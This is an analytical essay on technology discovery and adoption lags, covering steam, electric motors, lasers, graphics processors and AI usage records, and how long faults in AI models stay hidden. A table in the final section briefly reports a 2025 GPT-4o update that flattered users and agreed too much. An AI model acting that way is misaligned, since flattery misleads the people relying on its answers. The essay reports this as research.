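James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. To find out when steam raised British productivity most, Crafts added up two effects: workers had more steam power, and each unit of power became cheaper. He made separate estimates for railways and for stationary engines, which pumped mines and drove mills. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the yearly growth of output per worker.

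| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | None | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | None | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts put the lag between Watt's patent and the peak at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts it at about 100. The peak lasted from 81 to 101 years after the patent, so both figures are fair.

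People spent very little of that time finding out what engines were good for. Watt's first engines could only pump, but in 1781 he patented a way to make them turn a wheel, and within about five years a Nottinghamshire cotton mill was using one. Many mill owners stayed with water power because it was cheaper. Steam didn't supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, and in 1870 mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power.

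The engine itself had to improve first. Watt's design used low-pressure steam. In the early 1800s, Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, but they didn't pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. A high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5 pounds of coal to do work that required 12.5 pounds in Watt's engine. In a typical Lancashire mill, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from about £20 in 1830 to £8 in 1870.

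Railways account for about two-thirds of the peak. Watt's engine could not have pulled trains because it was far too heavy for its power, so locomotives had to run on high-pressure steam. Railways also needed strong iron rails and thousands of miles of track. Britain opened its first major line in 1830 and had about 7,000 miles by the early 1850s.

Between 1850 and 1870, 0.20 of the 0.38 points came directly from cheaper power and transport. The rest came from more engines and track, and owners would surely have bought less of both if the technology had stopped improving.

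The years from 1800 to 1830 are the closest this history comes to a halt in improvement. In Manchester, the price of steam power hardly fell between the turn of the century and the late 1830s. Even so, British steam power grew from 35,000 horsepower in 1800 to 160,000 in 1830. That is about 5.2% a year, not far below the roughly 6.6% a year of the next forty years, when costs were falling fast. The comparison is rough because Cornish engines and the machines in the mills did improve before 1830. The growth did little for the economy at the time, since steam engines still made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock in 1830.

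Crafts attributes the long delay to the time people took to understand steam's potential. An important part of that understanding came around 1850, when the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved coal. But this was a discovery about how to build engines, so the owner of a Watt engine could benefit only by buying a new one. The equivalent in AI would be a better way to train models, which would be useless under a weight freeze.

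### Electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the slow spread of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. He dated the light bulb to 1879 and the first central power stations to 1881. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

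*An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) gives the clearest explanation of the delay in factories, tracing the change through engineering journals of the time. Before electricity, a water wheel or steam engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use, and friction took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Owners also stacked their factories on many floors around the engine, according to History News Network's account of David's argument.

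Manufacturers first used electric motors in 1883, and they replaced the old system in three stages:

1. They took out the steam engine and put a large motor in its place, leaving the shafts and belts as they were. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. They divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors in this way.
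3. They gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether.

The motors of 1883 usually produced less than one horsepower, too little for the final arrangement in most factories. Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger motors in 1885. In 1892 Westinghouse began selling motors that ran on alternating current and made no sparks, which made them safer in textile mills full of lint.

As early as 1891, the engineer H. C. Spaulding told fellow engineers at a meeting that a whole printing house could already run with a motor on every press and no shafts or belts. The US Government Printing Office had done it before the end of the decade. In its tests, 13 presses used 12% less energy per sheet with their own motors than when driven as a group. With only five of the presses running, the saving was about 42%.

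Yet motors of all kinds didn't provide 78% of factory power until 1929. One obstacle was the cost of the motors. A motor shared by several machines could be fairly small, because they rarely all needed full power at once, but a machine with its own motor needed one big enough for its heaviest work. Individual motors therefore often needed five to seven times as much total capacity. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against them except on the largest machines, and some still defended group motors in 1926. Factories also needed a good supply of power. Many generated their own, and electricity companies didn't have more capacity than factories until 1917.

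Manufacturers also took time to see the main benefit of electric motors, which was that managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Salesmen at first promised lower coal bills, but energy was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making most products, so even a large saving hardly mattered. The head of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric motors even if they used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

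This part of the delay involved a real discovery about an existing invention. The motor could already let a factory do without its shafts, and people learned how much that was worth by trying it. It was an unapplied capability, in the sense used for the parish registers, and manufacturers took perhaps ten or twenty years to see how they could use it.

After 1919, growth in output per hour in American manufacturing rose from 1.3% to 3.1% a year. Devine thinks electric motors contributed a good deal, although large companies were also reorganising their management at the time.

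Electric motors are probably the best historical support for Mollick's view that organisations need ten years to work out what to do with AI. Good motors were on sale by the early 1890s, and factories took about thirty years to rebuild around them. But motors and electricity also became much cheaper over those years, so nobody knows how many factories would have converted at 1892 prices.

### Lasers

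Theodore Maiman built the first laser in May 1960, using a ruby crystal. People soon called it a solution looking for a problem, and now often cite it as an example of an invention whose uses came later.

| Use | First done | Kind of laser | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a tumour in a patient's eye | 1961 | Ruby | Little |
| Drilling holes in diamonds used for making wire | 1965 | Ruby | Little |
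| Measuring the distance to a reflector on the Moon | 1969 | Ruby, with very short pulses | Astronauts to leave the reflector there |
| Scanning groceries at a checkout | 1974 | Helium-neon | Printed barcodes and computers in shops |
| Carrying telephone calls through glass fibre | 1977 | Semiconductor | Glass that absorbed very little light |
| Playing compact discs | 1982 | Cheap semiconductor | Digital recordings and cheap chips to decode them |
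| Correcting short sight | Late 1980s | Excimer (ultraviolet) | Surgical equipment and trials |

The ruby laser could serve the first two uses in the table almost unchanged, and people found both within five years. The Moon measurement also used a ruby laser, nine years after the laser's invention, but nobody could have done it sooner because it needed the reflector that Apollo 11 took to the Moon. All the later uses needed another kind of laser.

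In his 1996 essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote that inventors often misjudge what their inventions are for. One of his examples is that lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, were at first unwilling to patent the laser because they saw no relevance to telephones. Lasers now carry most long-distance calls and internet traffic.

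The lawyers' mistake didn't delay the use of lasers for communication. They changed their minds, and in March 1960, two months before anyone had a working laser, Bell obtained a patent with "communications system" in its title. Clear enough glass was still missing. In the mid-1960s, ordinary optical glass absorbed about 99% of the light within 20 metres. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham calculated that purer glass could let 1% through after a kilometre, enough for a practical system, and Corning made fibre that good in 1970. In the same year, researchers first got semiconductor lasers to run continuously at room temperature. By 1977, telephone companies were carrying calls over fibre.

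Rosenberg gave several reasons for such misjudgements. New inventions usually start out primitive, and their value often depends on other inventions that don't exist yet. Inventors also tend to be working on one narrow problem. Guglielmo Marconi, for example, expected radio to be useful mainly where nobody could lay a wire, such as between ships. Such narrow thinking can hide uses that an invention could already serve, and it would affect people working with a fixed AI model too. But an invention's primitive form can make a use impossible even after someone has thought of it.

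Eye surgery with excimer lasers is a better example of discovery. These lasers, which produce ultraviolet light, were on sale by the late 1970s. In 1981 three researchers at IBM tried one on the remains of a Thanksgiving turkey and found that it cut tissue cleanly without burning it. The lasers had always been able to do this, but it took a few years for someone to try it. Surgeons first used one to correct a patient's sight about seven years after the turkey experiment.

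### Graphics processors

A graphics processor is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia popularised the name in 1999 with the GeForce 256, a chip for drawing the scenes in computer games. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its competitors. Companies now train nearly all large AI models on graphics processors or similar chips. The thirteen-year gap between the GeForce 256 and AlexNet does not by itself show that this use lay hidden all that time.

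The 1999 card could not have trained AlexNet. It offered programmers little beyond a fixed set of drawing operations and usually had 32 megabytes of memory. AlexNet's weights, about 60 million of them, take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and training requires more memory on top of that. The Toronto cards had three gigabytes each, almost a hundred times as much as the 1999 card.

Graphics processors became capable of running a simple neural network around 2002, when they gained programmable units that could handle decimal numbers with reasonable precision. By 2004 the Korean researchers Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung had run one on a graphics processor about 20 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people program the chips without having to write their calculations as graphics operations. In 2009 researchers at Princeton presented ImageNet,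 the collection of labelled photographs later used to train AlexNet.

Oh and Jung published about two years after the chip they used came out, and the Toronto cards were also about two years old in 2012. These lags are about as short as those recorded for AI models and have the same weakness, since hardly anyone still looks for new uses for a ten-year-old card.

### Where the years went

The next table divides the delays by cause. The figures are rough, and they overlap because people worked on several things at once, so they don't add up to the total.

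| Case | Finding the use | Improving the invention | Inventing complements | Reorganising work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power in Britain, 1769 to its peak in 1850–70 | About 5 years for mills, once engines could turn a wheel | About 75 years to high-pressure engines that paid in textile mills | About 60 years to the first major railway | About 20 years to build the main railway lines |
| A motor on each factory machine, 1883 to the 1920s | 8 years at most | 2 years to larger motors, 9 to alternating-current ones | About 35 years until electricity companies had more capacity than factories | About 30 years |
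| Telephone calls by laser, 1960 to 1977 | None | 10 years | 10 years to suitable glass, then 7 to working systems | Little by 1977 |
| Sight correction with excimer lasers, late 1970s to late 1980s | A few years | Little | About 7 years for equipment and trials | Little |
| Neural networks on graphics processors, 1999 to 2012 | About 2 years from the first suitable chip | 3 years to a suitable chip, 11 to the cards used in 2012 | 8 years to CUDA, 10 to ImageNet | Little |

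In every row, somebody found the use within about eight years of having a version that could serve it. By contrast, people were still making discoveries much later about drugs and the Commodore 64, which stayed the same. A better version tends to end the search for uses of the old one. Once high-pressure engines were cheap, for example, people had little reason to look for new uses for Watt's.

A weight freeze would stop only the improvements in the third column, and the other kinds of halt would still allow some of them. The electric motor would have lost the least from a freeze in the early 1890s, because its parts were already on sale. If Britain had frozen the steam engine in 1800, it would have had more steam-powered cotton mills but probably no railway network.

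### How long countries take to adopt

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The data cover 1820 to 2003 and include steamships, railways, telephones, cars, electricity and the internet.

They inferred the year of adoption from the amount of a technology in use, such as the tonnage of ships or the number of telephones. This amount usually rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and more slowly later. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has flattened, the first country probably adopted the technology later. For steam and motor ships, this method gave adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

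Comin and Hobijn had enough data to estimate the lag for 1,278 combinations of country and technology. They kept 836 of the estimates and rejected the rest as imprecise or implausible. Some implied, for example, that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The published version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45.

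These lags measure adoption and reveal almost nothing about discovery. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) describes them as the time a technology takes to arrive in each country. When a country got its first telephones fifty years after their invention, nobody there had to discover that a telephone could carry a voice. Likewise, the archives that haven't yet copied the first county's index of parish registers would be adopting a use that has already been discovered.

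In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 economies and found an average lag of 41 years. For solar power, which they date from the first silicon cell in 1954, the average was 56 years. People knew from the start that a solar cell turned light into electricity, but most countries waited because solar power cost too much for ordinary use until recently. For fourth-generation mobile networks, which date from 2009, the average was only two years, partly because phone companies already had masts, customers and earlier networks to build on.

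Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopt newer technologies faster. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Some of this decline could be due to the date the data end. The internet dates from 1983 in Fink and colleagues' list, so a study that stops in 2003 can't record a lag of more than 20 years for it, but could record a lag of two centuries for steamships. Judging AI models by their first year or two has the same problem. The cutoff can't explain the whole decline, because the trend was almost as steep among technologies invented before 1950, which had at least half a century to spread.

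If the trend continues, known uses of AI may spread much faster than electricity did. That could also speed up discovery a little, because more people would be working with the models and noticing new things.

### The inventions nobody cites

Writers on late uses tend to choose the same few inventions because those inventions gained late uses. They rarely mention an invention whose important uses were all found in its first ten years, because it makes a dull story. If 10 out of 100 inventions gain a major new use after thirty years, a writer who takes every example from those ten will make late uses look almost certain, when the true chance is one in ten.

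The hovercraft is a good example from the other ninety. It appeared in 1959, a year before the laser, and crossed the English Channel that July. Its supporters expected it to change transport on land and water. Over the next fifteen years, people tried it as a passenger ferry, a car ferry, a military vehicle and a train, and one company sold a lawn mower that floated on air. The British government cancelled the train in 1973, and the last car-carrying hovercraft stopped crossing the Channel in 2000. Hovercraft still carry passengers to the Isle of Wight, land troops on beaches and rescue people from mud and ice, but it is hard to name an important use found since the early 1970s.

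In 1960 the hovercraft would have looked more promising than the laser, because it had obvious uses and the laser had hardly any. People who now compare AI models with the laser are choosing, with hindsight, the invention that succeeded.

An invention can also be extremely valuable without gaining new uses. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, in 1794. The gin transformed American farming within a few decades and greatly strengthened slavery in the South, yet people still use cotton gins only to clean cotton. A gin is designed for one job, so it isn't a close parallel to a language model, but it shows that a large economic effect isn't evidence of many undiscovered uses.

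Even among general-purpose technologies, people tend to cite the slow ones. Crafts found that computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, almost twice what steam added to Britain's at its peak. Around 0.2 points of that may come from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but the rest exceeds the peak for steam. He thought the surprising thing was how much people had expected of computers so soon.

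The large studies of adoption don't solve this selection problem. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries, so their data could not include inventions that failed. A fairer study would list every invention from a given year that seemed notable at the time, then count the uses each one gained in later decades. The drug studies come closer because they start from the drugs that regulators approved. In the largest of them, only about a third of the drugs gained another approved use, fewer than one would expect from the stories of aspirin and thalidomide.

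## How are new uses found today, and what slows it?

Nobody keeps a list of the new uses people find for AI models. The nearest thing is the data AI companies publish about the requests they receive, which they sort into tasks people already do. These data show that people use AI for a very wide range of work, but for only a small part of most jobs. They can't show how often someone finds a use nobody had thought of. Most of the obstacles that people blame for low use limit how fast known uses spread, though some also stop people from finding new ones.

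### What the usage records show

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort work requests using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks that make up each occupation. An AI model matches each sampled request to the closest task.

Anthropic's Economic Index is a recurring report on how people use its Claude models. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations on the Claude website. In the March edition, that share was 19% (Anthropic, 2026).

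Anthropic gives reasons for the fall other than growth in rare uses. Programmers were moving from the website to tools that connect directly to the model. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and many new users asked about topics such as sports results and home maintenance. Almost every task in the sample had appeared in an earlier sample, and Anthropic found far fewer new tasks than in the previous edition. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, the ten most common tasks grew from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026.

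OpenAI's research gives a similar picture of ordinary use. In 2025 Chatterji and colleagues, who were OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard, analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and found, as OpenAI put it, that most were about everyday tasks. Outside work, 28.8% of use was for practical guidance and 24.4% for seeking information, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. At work, people mostly wanted help with writing, and usually asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise a text they already had.

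### Why a new use looks like an old one

Suppose an archivist is the first person to ask a model to index a parish register. The program that sorts requests has her message but usually no information about her job. It might well file the message under "Gather information from physical or electronic sources", along with many ordinary searches, and nobody reading the totals would notice the new use.

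Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that this kind of blurring is common. More than 15% of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data fell under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of US workers have jobs for which O*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of something larger, such as drafting a contract. The top ten tasks made up between 46% and 61% of use in records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but only 22% in Bick and colleagues' own survey, which asked nearly 14,000 US workers about the main tasks of their particular jobs. Much of the apparent concentration therefore comes from how the records are sorted into tasks. Anthropic's 19% is lower because it uses a much finer list. But the survey also offers only tasks from O*NET, so a worker who has found an unusual new use has no option to select for it.

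A fixed list can also make discovery seem to slow down. As more of the listed tasks turn up, fewer remain to appear for the first time, even if people keep finding new uses. Rare uses may not appear in the data. In a random sample of a million conversations, a use that accounts for one conversation in a million has about a 37% chance of being absent (*e*^−1). For a use ten times as rare, the chance is about 90%.

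In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) began sorting conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Categories this broad can hide a new use, because an index of surnames, for example, would be counted as a document. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users, who thought AI could do more of their work than the records for their occupations suggested. They may know of uses that the records miss, but the survey may also have reached unusually keen users, as Anthropic points out.

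### Who finds new uses?

New uses often come from someone who knows a job well and tries the model on it, as the archivist did. The records also contain signs of a related process, in which people take on work that someone else used to do. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI study, sorted more than 800,000 work messages from people in eight kinds of job. Generic tasks such as writing emails accounted for 61.5% of the messages, tasks from the user's own occupation for 21.8%, and tasks from other occupations for 16.8%. For example, a marketer might fix a web page instead of waiting for a developer. Designers had the highest share of messages about other occupations' work, at 35.2%.

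Among people who sent a typical number of messages, the share was 18.9% in groups of two to five accounts and 16.3% in groups of more than a hundred. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small firms may have no specialist to ask. Most of these uses are new only to the person who finds them. Developers, for example, were already using AI to fix web pages.

Some workers use AI much more than researchers expected. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with predictions from "exposure scores", which estimate how much AI could help in each occupation. The scores predicted that 39% of special education teachers would use AI at work, but 71% did. For laundry and dry-cleaning workers, the figures were 21% and 49%. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that workers with more freedom over how they work find uses that the scores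 didn't anticipate.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Bick and colleagues included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and with 20 people a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Some of the largest gaps in a long list will also be due to chance. The survey didn't record uses in enough detail to identify new ones, so the laundry workers may have been writing ordinary price lists.

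People who get AI working for one task seem to carry it over to others. Bick and colleagues estimated that when a worker's use of AI on other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it on a given task rises by 5 to 7 points. They used differences in workers' tasks to try to rule out the explanation that some people are just keener on AI. This works only if keener people don't choose jobs with more tasks suited to AI.

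Heavy users, however, may not have a much wider range of uses than everyone else, even though they use AI far more. In its report on business use, OpenAI (2025) found that employees at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median employee. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. But OpenAI has also claimed that its power users apply AI to a wider range of tasks.

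Direct measures of the range of tasks people use AI for show much smaller differences, although they compare experienced users with newer ones instead of heavy users with light ones. On the Claude website, the top ten tasks made up 20.7% of use among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% among newer users. Bick and colleagues found that workers who were already using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. The average worker in the survey did 4.7 tasks in all. Chin and Richmond think heavy users' extra messages may come from repeating their core work, such as coding or editing.

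Part of the growth in tokens also comes from agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long jobs step by step and write a lot as they work. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of value, and Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that the company's study didn't cover return on investment.

### How much people use AI at work

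The best figures on working hours come from Bick and colleagues' survey. The latest are in *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The main source on firms is a government survey that represents all US businesses. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) both cover it. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

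| What was measured | Result | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Share of all working hours with help from AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Share of all working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 | Census Bureau |
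| The same, counting firms by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Surveyed organisations using AI in at least one function | 88% | 2025 | AI Index, in The National |
| Organisations using agents | Under 10% in almost every function | 2025 | AI Index, in The National |

The results for organisations differ so much because the surveys cover different groups and use different wording. Most US businesses are small, and large ones use AI more. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so older figures are not comparable with newer ones (Federal Reserve, 2026).

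Use is growing slowly from a low level. Workers had help from AI for 4.1% of their working hours in 2024. If the 6.3% of hours all came from people who used AI that week, those people had its help for about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Among firms that use AI in a business function, 57% use it in only one to three functions, according to TechInformed's report on a paper by Census Bureau and University of Maryland researchers.

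Most of this gap is about adoption. For more than 40% of the tasks in Bick and colleagues' survey, over a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, so somebody has clearly found the use. But that share exceeds half for fewer than 3% of the tasks.

### Abilities that work only some of the time

In December 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argued that companies often can't use models' capabilities because the models aren't reliable enough. They called this the capability-reliability gap, and compared unreliable models to a food delivery app that works 80% of the time (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Is AI progress slowing down?*). They added that people often have to find a separate way to improve reliability for each application, although the reasoning models that were then new seemed more reliable.

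Suppose a job takes time *t* by hand, checking the model's version takes time *c*, and the model is right with probability *p*. If a person checks everything and redoes the failures, each job takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*t* on average, so the model saves time only if *c* is less than *pt*. If the model is right 80% of the time, an archivist who can transcribe a page in ten minutes saves time only if she can check one in under eight. For faded handwriting, checking may take as long as transcribing, because she has to puzzle out every name either way. Even a model that is right 99% of the time would then save her no time, unless she can accept some errors.

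Unreliability mostly delays the spread of uses that people have already discovered. For example, an archivist may know that a model can read a page but not trust it to do so reliably. Unreliability can also delay discovery, because an ability that works one time in ten will look absent to most people who try it once. Thousands of people try models on common jobs, so someone will succeed, but a rare job may get only one attempt.

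In an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The tools may simply not have been good enough yet for that work. The National, a newspaper that cites the experiment, blames obstacles within organisations, but these were individual programmers working on code they knew very well, so reorganising a company would probably not have helped them. The tools are also old now, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

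### Data, workplaces and the law

OpenAI says agents need access to a company's data and tools, and that office work has been harder for them than programming partly because many office tasks give them little context. In the firms it classes as leading, 21% of weekly users had plugins, which connect a model to company data and tools, compared with 9% in typical firms. This doesn't prove that access causes heavier use, since firms that rely on AI have more reason to install plugins. OpenAI also has an interest in selling them.

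Lack of access delays discovery as well as adoption. If a hospital's archivist can't connect a model to the old admission books, she can't learn what the model would find in them, and neither can outsiders who have the model but not the books.

Firms also have to change how they work. OpenAI claimed in a 2025 report that the main constraint is now organisations' readiness rather than the models, though it sells models and so has an interest in that conclusion. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that six months after a firm adopted ChatGPT, its early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than its executives. The people most likely to find a new use may therefore have the least power to reorganise work around it.

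The need to reorganise mainly slows adoption, but it can also delay discovery, because some uses become visible only after a firm has changed how it works. The benefits of new factory layouts, for example, became clear only after factories had reorganised around electric motors. Similarly, a firm where every document waits a week for a manager's signature won't learn what it could do with drafts produced in five minutes.

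Legal limits seem to matter most where work involves private records or someone's health. Based on exposure scores alone, 61% of medical secretaries were expected to use AI, but only 17% did. Among workers who prescribe treatments or medical devices, 26% were expected to use AI for that task, but only 5% did. Bick and colleagues attribute this to privacy rules, liability and the cost of errors, though they inferred these reasons rather than asking workers. Legal limits don't explain all of these differences, because receptionists were even further below their prediction, at 8% instead of 54%, while half of the workers who research laws and precedents used AI for it, about twice the predicted share.

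A rule that only limits use delays adoption, but researchers can usually still test the model and publish what they find. Discovery is delayed too if the rule stops anyone from giving the model the records. During a halt, lawmakers could relax such rules, and software companies could build systems that comply with them, without retraining a model.

### People who gave up

Someone who got a poor answer from a chatbot in 2023 may not have tried again, even though later models could do the job. This would delay discovery most in small trades, where the person who gave up may be the only one who would have thought of the use.

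The worry is reasonable, but none of the usage records measure it. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same task, and 4 when it also allowed for the model, country and type of use. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better. But Anthropic can't see the people who signed up and left, and those who stayed are probably the ones Claude worked for. Anthropic also had Claude judge whether each conversation was successful.

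The closest evidence is about people who never tried the better models. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI* reports that 14% of OpenAI's monthly business users had never used a reasoning model. They were still using the product, but they may have been judging AI by its weaker models. Under a weight freeze, old failures would be a better guide to what a model can do than they are now, although a new scaffold could still make them out of date.

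### Does low use mean large unused potential?

In Bick and colleagues' model, a worker uses AI for a task if the gain is greater than the cost of adopting it. Low use could therefore mean that adoption is costly, which people could fix during a halt, or that the gain is small because the AI isn't good enough. The National argues that companies have hardly begun to use the AI they already have, and that even a sudden pause in development would leave them "an enormous backlog of economically valuable opportunities", but low use alone doesn't show that this backlog exists.

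The gaps between predicted and actual use don't show how much potential is left. Bick and colleagues' prediction for an occupation is roughly the average level of use in occupations with similar exposure scores, so some occupations must fall below it and others above it, whatever the total potential is. Medical secretaries use AI less than comparable workers, but those workers could be close to the limit of what AI can usefully do, or far from it.

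Differences between people with the same task are better evidence of unused potential. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in who uses AI for what, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. If some people find a model useful for a task and others don't try it, the second group is probably missing something. But two people who both "prepare reports" may write very different reports, and the model may be good enough for only one of them.

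However, low use may sometimes mean that the models aren't yet good enough. Between February 2026 and the summer, the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew 108-fold in its customers' legal departments, presumably from a very small number, and only fivefold among engineers. OpenAI says agents became useful outside programming partly because models got larger and were better trained. If that is right, lawyers used Codex little in February partly because the models weren't ready, and a weight freeze that month would have prevented some of the growth.

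Using AI for ten times as many hours also would not save ten times as much time. Workers currently report saving about 21 minutes for every hour they use AI (2.2 divided by 6.3). They have probably started with the tasks where it helps most, so it should save less time on later ones.

Even a large backlog would be mostly known uses. The National's examples are customer service, software development, finance, procurement and marketing, areas where many firms already use AI.

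## How long do limitations stay hidden?

As more people use a model, they discover its faults as well as its uses. Some faults in AI systems went unnoticed for about three years, longer than the nineteen months researchers took to measure GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning. People noticed others within days, once millions had encountered them. How quickly a fault is noticed seems to depend mostly on how often it appears and whether anyone can tell that something is wrong.

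| System and release | Fault | When people found it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Erratic replies to certain strings of letters | January 2023 | Over three years |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | The same | January 2023 | About two and a half years |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | Recalls a fact in one direction only | September 2023 | Just over three years |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | The same | September 2023 | Six months |
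| KataGo, a Go program, 2019 | Loses large rings of stones | By November 2022 | About three years |
| GPT-4o update, 24–25 April 2025 | Flatters and agrees too much | 27 April 2025 | About three days |

### Two faults in GPT-3

Before a language model reads text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a list of 50,257 tokens. In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins found that some of these tokens made both models behave erratically. Many of them made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt, even on settings that should have made every answer identical.

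*SolidGoldMagikarp II* explains that the researchers found the fault by accident. They were grouping tokens by the numbers that represent them inside GPT-2 and a similar model, and the same odd tokens kept appearing near the centre of the whole set. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces where the strings came from. One may be a scrap of code from an online shop that was in the text used to build the list of tokens but not in the text used for training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that if a token hardly ever appears in training, the model never forms a stable representation of it.

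OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT by mid-February 2023, but GPT-4 had a similar problem. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, showed that GPT-4 turned the string into "jndl" or "JDL" when asked to repeat it. Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the troublesome text into different tokens when a model's weights can't be changed, so people could use this repair under a weight freeze.

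Few users type such strings, which helps explain the long lag. The second fault affects questions that anyone might ask. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people who don't exist, with 30 different wordings of each fact. For facts that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts that put the name first, it was right 50% of the time in the order it had learned and 0% in reverse.

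Berglund and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the names of those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten tries at each question. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid some questions about private individuals, which would lower the second figure. But Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

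People could have asked GPT-3 questions like these in 2020, but the effect went unreported until 2023, when three research groups described it at about the same time using quite different methods. A likely reason for the delay is that the failure looks like an ordinary gap in the training data. A user who got no answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would assume the data didn't cover her, and would have no reason to try the question the other way round.

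Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts are rare. They greatly reduced it by training models on text in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes another remedy. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that such remedies work when training makes the model predict both halves of a fact, and that the model then seems to store the two directions as separate entries. Researchers were therefore still working on the flaw in 2026, but studies of training methods don't show how often the newest commercial models fail on reversed questions.

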